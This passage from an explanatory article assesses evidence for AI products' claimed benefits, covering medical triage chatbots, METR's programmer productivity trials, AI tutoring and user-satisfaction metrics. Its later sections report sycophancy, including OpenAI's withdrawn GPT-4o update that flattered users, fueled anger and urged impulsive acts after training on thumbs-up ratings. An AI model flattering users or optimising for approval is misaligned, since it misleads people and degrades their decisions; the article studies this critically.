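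Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases to six AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the original emergency cases.

| | Answer is a letter | Answer is free text |
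|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Measured failures increased when the models could answer freely, although OpenAI's objection might suggest the opposite. This was partly because of the scoring. With the rewritten cases, every free-text "failure" was advice that the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, although it typically told the patient to be seen that day. Many replies added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was above a certain level, and the graders had to turn this conditional advice into one letter.

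In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of responses when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they wrote freely. The team first concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger study. A clinician who checked a sample of the responses also doubted that the patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

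The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how dangerous ChatGPT Health is, but some of the failures are harder to dismiss. In 5 of 16 responses, the product told a patient whose lab results showed ketoacidosis to see a doctor within a day or two. The six models Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested recommended emergency care for that case in every run and format, so the failure may have been specific to ChatGPT Health or to the model it used at the time.

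No published study appears to have retested ChatGPT Health itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access it in their region, so they tested models through an API. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, the January version used a small GPT‑5 model, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI says that GPT‑5.5 Instant, which free users now get, is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Rerunning the same 60 cases could help check this claim, preferably with more kinds of emergency and a chance for the chatbot to ask questions.

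A chatbot's confidence rating is little help in finding its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses that underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23.

### Beating doctors on simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* with a much more favorable result. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models to work like a panel of physicians. The study compared the system with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

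The study had a better comparison group than an earlier one. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a 2025 test of MAI-DxO on 304 of the journal's cases. The system diagnosed 85% of them correctly and the physicians about 20%, but the physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials, which may partly explain their higher score, as may other differences between the studies.

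Microsoft could use the new result to claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians with reference materials. The emergency cases also weaken the argument that the system is good only at rare diseases. But Microsoft would need other evidence to claim that doctors make better diagnoses with MAI-DxO's help, or that patients recover more often. A worried parent also can't use the result to decide whether to trust a consumer chatbot, because the parent would use a different product and would have to describe the symptoms personally.

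MAI-DxO's success is compatible with ChatGPT Health's failures because identifying a disease and deciding how quickly someone needs care are different tasks. In some of the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but still recommended waiting.

### Conversations with simulated users

Testing a chatbot that asks questions requires someone to answer them. A simulated user is a language model that does this. The tester gives it a description of a person and some rules, for example: "You are 36 and have asthma. You have been wheezing for 12 hours. Mention your inhaler only if asked, and then say you have used it four times. You are worried about the cost of an ambulance." Software passes messages between this model and the chatbot until the chatbot makes a recommendation or the conversation reaches a set length. A grader then scores the transcript.

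Simulated users are cheap because nobody has to recruit, pay or supervise them. A company can run thousands of conversations overnight, including some about situations it would be wrong to put real people in, such as a suicidal crisis. It can also test two versions of its product with the same simulated user.

Scoring whole conversations can reveal faults that may not be visible in a single reply. One model tested in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, failed nearly a third of its conversations on communication quality. It repeated phrases like "You've got this" so often that they buried important medical advice. In *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental health support, researchers told the grader to penalize long messages. Instructing the models to write no more than four sentences at a time largely restored the usual pattern of scores,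 so a company might fix overlong messages without training a new model.

The main weakness of simulated users is that their instructions usually include the facts of the case. The simulated asthma patient's instructions mention inhaler use, which marks it as relevant. A real patient may not know that it is relevant, may have lost count of how often they used the inhaler, or may answer a different question. Testers can instruct a simulated user to be vague or forgetful, but they then have to guess how vague and forgetful people are. A language model also tends to write clearly and keep answering, while real people misread advice or give up halfway through. Even a thousand runs of one model may simulate much the same patient each time.

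It is even riskier to ask the simulated user what it would do next and count the answer as a human decision, because the answer mostly shows how one language model interprets another. In the UK trial of chatbots and levels of care, neither simulated patients nor standard medical benchmarks predicted the failures with human participants.

A company that wants to rely on simulated users should first have real people discuss the same cases with the same product. The simulation can identify the better version without matching every result. If people choose the right level of care 50% of the time with one version and 55% with another, a simulation that gives 75% and 80% overstates both results but still ranks the versions correctly. If it gives 80% and 75%, the company would release the worse version. A simulation that matches real people on mild complaints might not match them in emergencies.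 The company would also have to check again after changing the model that plays the user.

As a simpler alternative, Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance. If the chatbot asks about inhaler use, it always gets the same answer. This removes one source of random variation and lets the chatbot ask questions before making a recommendation, though the script can't cover every question a chatbot might ask.

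### Fast refutations and version comparisons

Prepared cases are most useful for showing that a system can't reliably do something, and they can produce results quickly. The Mount Sinai team collected its main results in three days. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot always recognizes emergencies, as with accessiBe's claim about "any website". Testing a claim that it *usually* recognizes them requires a representative sample. For either claim, physicians have to agree that the test cases are emergencies.

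These tests are also useful for comparing versions of a product. On the full HealthBench, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT‑4o and 67.2% for a version of GPT‑5, a difference too large for a few ambiguous criteria to explain. Smaller differences are less dependable. A smaller GPT‑5 model scored 3 points lower than that version on the full benchmark but slightly higher on the part where physicians had agreed on the criteria.

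Testing both versions on the same cases makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a company has 500 written cases, and its old version gives the right advice in 400 of them. The new version corrects 30 of the old mistakes but makes 10 new ones, so it gets 420 right. If the company had used a different set of 500 cases for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point improvement would be about −1 to 9 points. With the same cases, it is about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The company can also have a doctor review the 10 new mistakes before the release to check whether several involve serious conditions such as heart attacks.

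## Controlled studies with real users

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have to describe their symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. In their UK trial, Bean and colleagues recorded the conversations as well as the decisions, so they could see where things went wrong.

### Ten illnesses and three chatbots

Each of the 1,298 participants played the part of a patient. The ten cases included a cold, gallstones and pneumonia. In another, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each case described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, and participants had to work out which details mattered. They then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

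The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each full case directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
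| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care.

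The trial assigned people to use a chatbot at random, so the difference in results is good evidence that using these chatbots made people worse at naming medical conditions. But patients can go to a hospital without knowing what disease they have, so choosing the right level of care probably matters more to them. The trial would not have supported an advertisement claiming that one of these chatbots helps people decide where to seek care.

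In their public summary, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is blunter than their paper. The claim is fair for identifying medical conditions, but people chose a level of care about equally well with or without AI.

The models' own mistakes also limited how much they could help. Working alone, they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, so a user who described every symptom perfectly and copied the model's answer would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

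Users did not necessarily notice that the model hadn't helped them. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes.

### How the right answer got lost

The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the whole case, but did so in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

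The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message, though they had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. A doctor would probably have asked the other person whether the headache was sudden.

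Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct. They would have done only slightly worse by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

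The scoring may exaggerate this last loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was relevant, so a chatbot that suggested several had more chances to be right than a person who wrote down one. But the control group answered the same question under the same rule and did better, so the scoring can't explain the whole result.

A company would need different fixes for these problems. A chatbot that asks how the headache started would help people who don't know what to mention, but it would do less for someone who receives three possible diagnoses and remembers the wrong one. That person might need one clear recommendation and the reason for it.

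### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

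The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, so a company could not reliably estimate how users would do by subtracting a fixed amount, say 40 points, from its benchmark score. The scores gave little indication even of which cases users would find hard.

Simulated users came closer on average, but the gap was still large. GPT-4o played the patient and was told to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and act as though it had no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures are well above those for real people. The real people had received the same written cases, so the simulated patients had no extra facts, but they may have been better at passing on the important ones.

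The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. Ten of them discussed each case with each model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people given the same case and chatbot often disagreed.

Where simulated patients chose the right level of care 10 percentage points more often, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. With ten cases per model, these estimates are imprecise, and the data on levels of care are compatible with a moderate relationship. Still, a company that relied on this simulation would have expected its chatbot to help people, but real users got no measurable help.

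### Pretend symptoms and old models

The trial's most obvious limitation is that nobody in it was ill. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and might describe the pain better than a person role-playing from a written case, but might also be too frightened to read a long reply. But role-play is probably not the only reason people leave things out. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations about health with language models, finds that real users may also omit context unintentionally and get misleading responses as a result.

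The trial also required people to use the chatbot. In ordinary life, someone might ask a chatbot about a rash but call an ambulance for chest pain, so a company could reasonably argue that its product helps with the questions people choose to ask it. The researchers connected to the models through APIs, so they did not test ChatGPT itself.

The trial also tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. In an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, members of the team answer the objection that their models are out of date by saying that studies of newer versions for patient triage "suggest the same problems remain". This is a weak reply if those studies scored only the chatbot's answers, as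 the test of ChatGPT Health did. The trial's main finding concerns how users and the model interact, and a newer model that asks better questions might change that considerably.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

Some evidence suggests that a product's design can matter more than its model's medical knowledge. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which members of the public decided how urgently a patient needed care, then decided again after using either a language model or a symptom-assessment app. Such apps typically lead people through a series of questions. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a high-performing app but stayed at about 55% with the language model.

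Some of the improvement among the app's users could have come from considering each case a second time. However, the language model's users also considered each case twice and didn't improve. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that software can help ordinary people with this decision, which makes it harder to blame users for the chatbots' failure to help.

Google ran a much larger study of the effect of asking questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini Flash 2.0. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either freely or from a standard set taught in medical schools. Each conversation ended with a list of possible diagnoses, and two weeks later the researchers asked participants what diagnosis, if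 any, a healthcare provider had given them.

All four chatbots that asked questions were significantly more likely to include the provider's diagnosis in their lists than the one that didn't. They all used the same underlying model, so the difference must come from how they conducted the interview. The symptoms were also real, so the study avoids the role-play problem.

Breda and Sunshine also had doctors read the transcripts and write their own lists. When other doctors ranked the lists without knowing who wrote them, they put the chatbot's first in 53% of cases. If the three lists in each comparison had been equally good, each would have come first about a third of the time. However, the doctors who wrote lists were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask the patient anything.

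Google could use this study to claim that its chatbots make better lists of diagnoses when they ask questions. It would need another study to claim that the chatbots help people, because the researchers evaluated the lists and not what participants did after reading them. A correct list may not help, since people in the UK trial often ignored correct suggestions. The Google study also had no group without AI, and the researchers could check the lists only for participants who saw a healthcare provider and reported back.

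Users might lose patience with a chatbot that asks questions, because it takes longer to give an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that 130 participants with real health questions rated such a chatbot as more helpful than the ordinary version, so the delay may not put users off. Their ratings don't show whether the advice was more accurate. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomized study with the healthcare company Included Health that could provide better evidence about actual patients.

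### Programmers who felt faster

Even experts can misjudge whether a tool saves time, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Time savings seem easier to judge than the quality of medical advice, since users can look at a clock. The researchers work at Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems.

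The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, programmers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

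Assigning tasks instead of people meant that each programmer served as their own comparison. It let the researchers learn something from only 16 people, who completed 246 tasks between them. The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the programmers' predictions and the measured result look like this:

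| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What programmers predicted beforehand | 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 48 minutes |
| What the researchers measured | 71 minutes |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the true slowdown could have been very small. The error in the programmers' beliefs is better established than the slowdown, because the 20% saving they reported is far outside this interval. A company that surveyed these 16 people could have honestly advertised that users say they save a fifth of their time. Microsoft's survey of Copilot users has the same weakness.

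Becker and colleagues looked for explanations in recordings of the programmers' screens. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. Several said it lacked unwritten knowledge of how the project worked. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may be a benefit even if the work takes longer.

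Other studies of AI coding tools had found large gains, partly because they measured different things. In one, programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but this is a small, standard exercise, and similar ones probably appear many times in AI models' training data. Other researchers counted lines of code or completed pieces of work. In METR's trial, tasks took longer when programmers could use AI, but the programmers also wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task. A company that counted lines of code would have reported this as a large improvement.

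The trial had weaknesses too. Programmers timed themselves, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The researchers checked many possible explanations for the slowdown, and found a similar one among people with prior Cursor experience. They also warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general, since a beginner or someone starting a new project might save a lot of time.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

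METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable estimates of the true effect.

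The study ran into a problem because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Withholding tasks from a study can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for one of them and makes no difference to the other two, so it cuts the total from 180 minutes to 150. If the programmer withholds the task that AI speeds up, the researchers see only the other two and conclude that AI saves no time.

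For this reason, METR believes that its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside blogger's analysis of the same data, gives this some support. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. The tasks that programmers kept out of the experiment may have benefited even more.

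People now run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait, which also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. If an agent takes an hour to finish a task but needs ten minutes of the user's attention, it isn't obvious whether the task took an hour or ten minutes.

The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the coding tools that companies sell today, which are far more capable. The finding that people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them may last, though it comes from only 16 people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower median estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more *valuable* their work had become. Speed and value can differ when, for example, someone uses AI to build an attractive chart of their data in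 ten minutes but would never have spent a day on it otherwise.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have given more realistic answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. The survey also can't show how large the true gains are. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

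### Practice with AI, exams without it

For students, what they can do after a task often matters more than finishing it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI affected learning among high school students practicing math. One group used GPT Base, which gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning. A comparison group practiced without AI.

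*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students solved more practice problems correctly while they had AI. After the researchers took it away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. The GPT Base users had apparently relied on it to get through the practice problems without learning how to solve them.

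A company selling GPT Base could truthfully advertise that students solve more problems with it, and a parent would probably take this to mean they learn more math. This is a real example of the reversal that Mondal and Bhardwaj's definition of utility allows.

GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, so banning AI is not the only way to protect learning. But avoiding harm is a weaker result, and a company would need to show higher grades on unaided exams before advertising that its product improves learning.

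A trial with medical students had a much more positive result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. Each group had 34 students. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly, and nobody in the control group did.

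Unlike the participants in the UK trial, these students benefited greatly from a language model. Their years of medical training may have helped them know which details to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. The tasks and models also differed, so training may not be the whole explanation. A company can't assume that a benefit for medical students extends to the general public.

The paper's title claims more than this result shows, because the students had the model's help when they answered. Their success is comparable to the high school students' success during practice. To find out whether the model improved the students' own reasoning, researchers would have to test them again without it, preferably some months later.

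Doctors may have such tools for the rest of their careers, and for a claim about the quality of diagnoses in a hospital that always provides the tool, the aided result is the relevant one. But doctors also need to notice when the tool is wrong. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the math experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the AI's advice and checking whether students who trained with the tool catch as many of them as students who trained without it.

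## User satisfaction, preference and self-reported benefit

Controlled studies take time to arrange, whereas a company with a popular chatbot collects feedback from its users every day. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two replies, fill in surveys, and either keep using the product or stop. These data can be good evidence that users like a product, which is a different claim from saying that it makes them better off.

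| Measure | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings and thumbs | People who responded liked the answers | What everyone else thought, and whether the answers were right |
| Side-by-side choice | People prefer one reply to another | Whether either reply is any good |
| Retention, the share of users who stay | People keep choosing the product | Whether they stay for the benefit, out of habit, or because of a contract |
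| A/B test | A new version raises ratings or usage | Whether either version is better than nothing |
| Survey about benefit | Users believe the product helps them | Whether it does |

An A/B test gives some users a new version of a product, usually at random, and compares them with users of the old one. When assignment is random, the test is a randomized trial, and a large company can run it with far more people than most academic studies. Its weaknesses as evidence of benefit are that companies tend to measure approval and usage, which their software records automatically, and that the comparison group still has the old version. One version can therefore score clearly higher even if both give bad medical advice.

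### Testing a preference

The claim "Users prefer our assistant" is fairly easy to test. People should try the alternatives without knowing which is which, and ideally their choice should have consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people discuss a series of decisions with chatbots and asked them after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one. A randomly chosen 1% of participants could get what they asked for, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. People asked for the same chatbot 5 to 6 percentage points more often after talking to GPT-5.2 than after talking to the older GPT-4o. OpenAI could fairly cite this as evidence that people prefer the newer model for such conversations.

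A small change in wording can make a preference claim stronger than the evidence supports. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% liked the agreeable chatbot best. That is far above the third expected by chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 59%, so the results barely support the claim that "most people prefer it".

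People who chose the agreeable chatbot often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company could cite this result to claim that people find its chatbot easy to talk to, but not that it gives better advice.

### Why satisfied users can be wrong

Most people never rate a reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot helps in 500 out of 1,000 conversations. If users click thumbs-up in 10% of the conversations where it helps and thumbs-down in 2% of the others, the company receives 50 positive ratings and 10 negative ones. It could report that 83% of ratings are positive, although the chatbot helped in only half of the conversations.

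Surveys of current users, like Microsoft's survey about Copilot, miss people who gave up on the product. People may also expect a tool to help because they chose it or paid for it, which may partly explain why the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed.

Users also can't see what would have happened without the product. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. These discussions had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations, so advertising that three out of four users act on the advice would not show that it benefits them. Professionals have the same difficulty. Clinicians who approve of AI Consult,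 an assistant used in Kenyan clinics, can tell whether it interrupts their work, but not how many of their patients would have recovered without it.

People can keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less, so retention is not necessarily more trustworthy than a survey, even though it records what people do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

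In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the sessions, and did so faster with the warm versions. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. A company that ran a one-day test would overestimate how much people would like the warm version a month later, and if it looked only at who came back, it could mistake attachment for benefit.

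### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it excessively agreed with users or flattered them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

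In OpenAI's testing, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. For A/B tests, the company typically looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its release process. The company chose to rely on the positive data rather than the testers' impressions.

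OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

Users may well have liked the update, as the A/B test suggested. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as sufficient evidence that the update was good for them. The company had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, and its early assessment is that this helped weaken another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have not improved. OpenAI gives no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly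 users preferred the update or which of its several changes they liked.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations. User feedback still has a place in this process, since it was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring that weekend when it discovered the problem.

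### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgment. An October 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged the poster in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended the poster's behavior or criticized it. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions about as often as leading commercial models do or to disapprove of them.

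In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The effects on judgment were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less, but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgment.

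The experiments are good evidence that people can rate a chatbot more highly while it makes them less willing to consider that they were wrong. They are weaker evidence that flattery makes people's judgment worse. They had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so the disapproving chatbot could have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, no independent judge had decided who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

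Two of the same researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also worked on Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, which did include a neutral chatbot. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that it matters a great deal what the flattering chatbot is compared with. Neutral replies are also hard to write, and Cheng and colleagues had left them out because people often took them as approval.

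Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with using none, and found more favorable results. Each participant made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. They stated their initial leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided straight away. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But on average it moved people away from their leanings, and it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

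One explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people had not considered. Flattery still made the chatbot less useful, because a version told to be more sycophantic no longer moved people away from their leanings. The decisions also differed from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in that few people have much pride invested in their estimate of a stranger's taxes.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether users like flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no significant difference in satisfaction between an ordinary chatbot and two more flattering versions. A version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary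 one. People apparently like agreement better than criticism or neutrality, but ordinary chatbots may already agree with them about as much as they want.

A satisfaction score can also miss large differences in accuracy. In a separate test, software repeatedly challenged each of Naveed and Fain's chatbots on factual questions. The accurate version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most flattering one 9%. The people who rated the chatbots were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day workweek, so they may never have encountered these errors. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the same chatbots on emails they had written. Their final drafts did not differ significantly in quality, so the accurate version was rated lower without producing measurably better emails.

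Confidence is an especially poor proxy for benefit because it can rise whether or not people become more accurate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, both confidence and accuracy rose. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and the default chatbot made them more confident but no closer to the truth. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that beginners did poorly at fixing machine learning code with a highly sycophantic assistant, and that most users did not notice the sycophancy.

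### When the user's report is the outcome

Someone who talks to a chatbot may want only comfort. If they say they feel comforted, no outside measurement can show they are wrong. The same is true of enjoyment, and largely of ease of use.

Dismissing users' reports of benefit can be paternalistic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyzed users' discussions about ChatGPT, found that some people defended ChatGPT's validation by citing principles of psychotherapy, while others complained that they couldn't trust its evaluations. Researchers who count willingness to apologize as a good outcome are also making a value judgment. A person whose partner mistreats them may be right to stop apologizing, and a chatbot that says so may be giving good advice.

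An evaluator can have reason to discount a user's rating without overriding the user's values. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was echoing their views. Someone who wanted an honest opinion and received flattery did not get what they wanted, even if they rated it highly.

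The paternalism objection is also stronger against banning a flattering chatbot than against testing its maker's claims about it. A company can advertise the chatbot as comforting and use users' reports as evidence. It needs other evidence only if it also advertises that the chatbot gives good advice.

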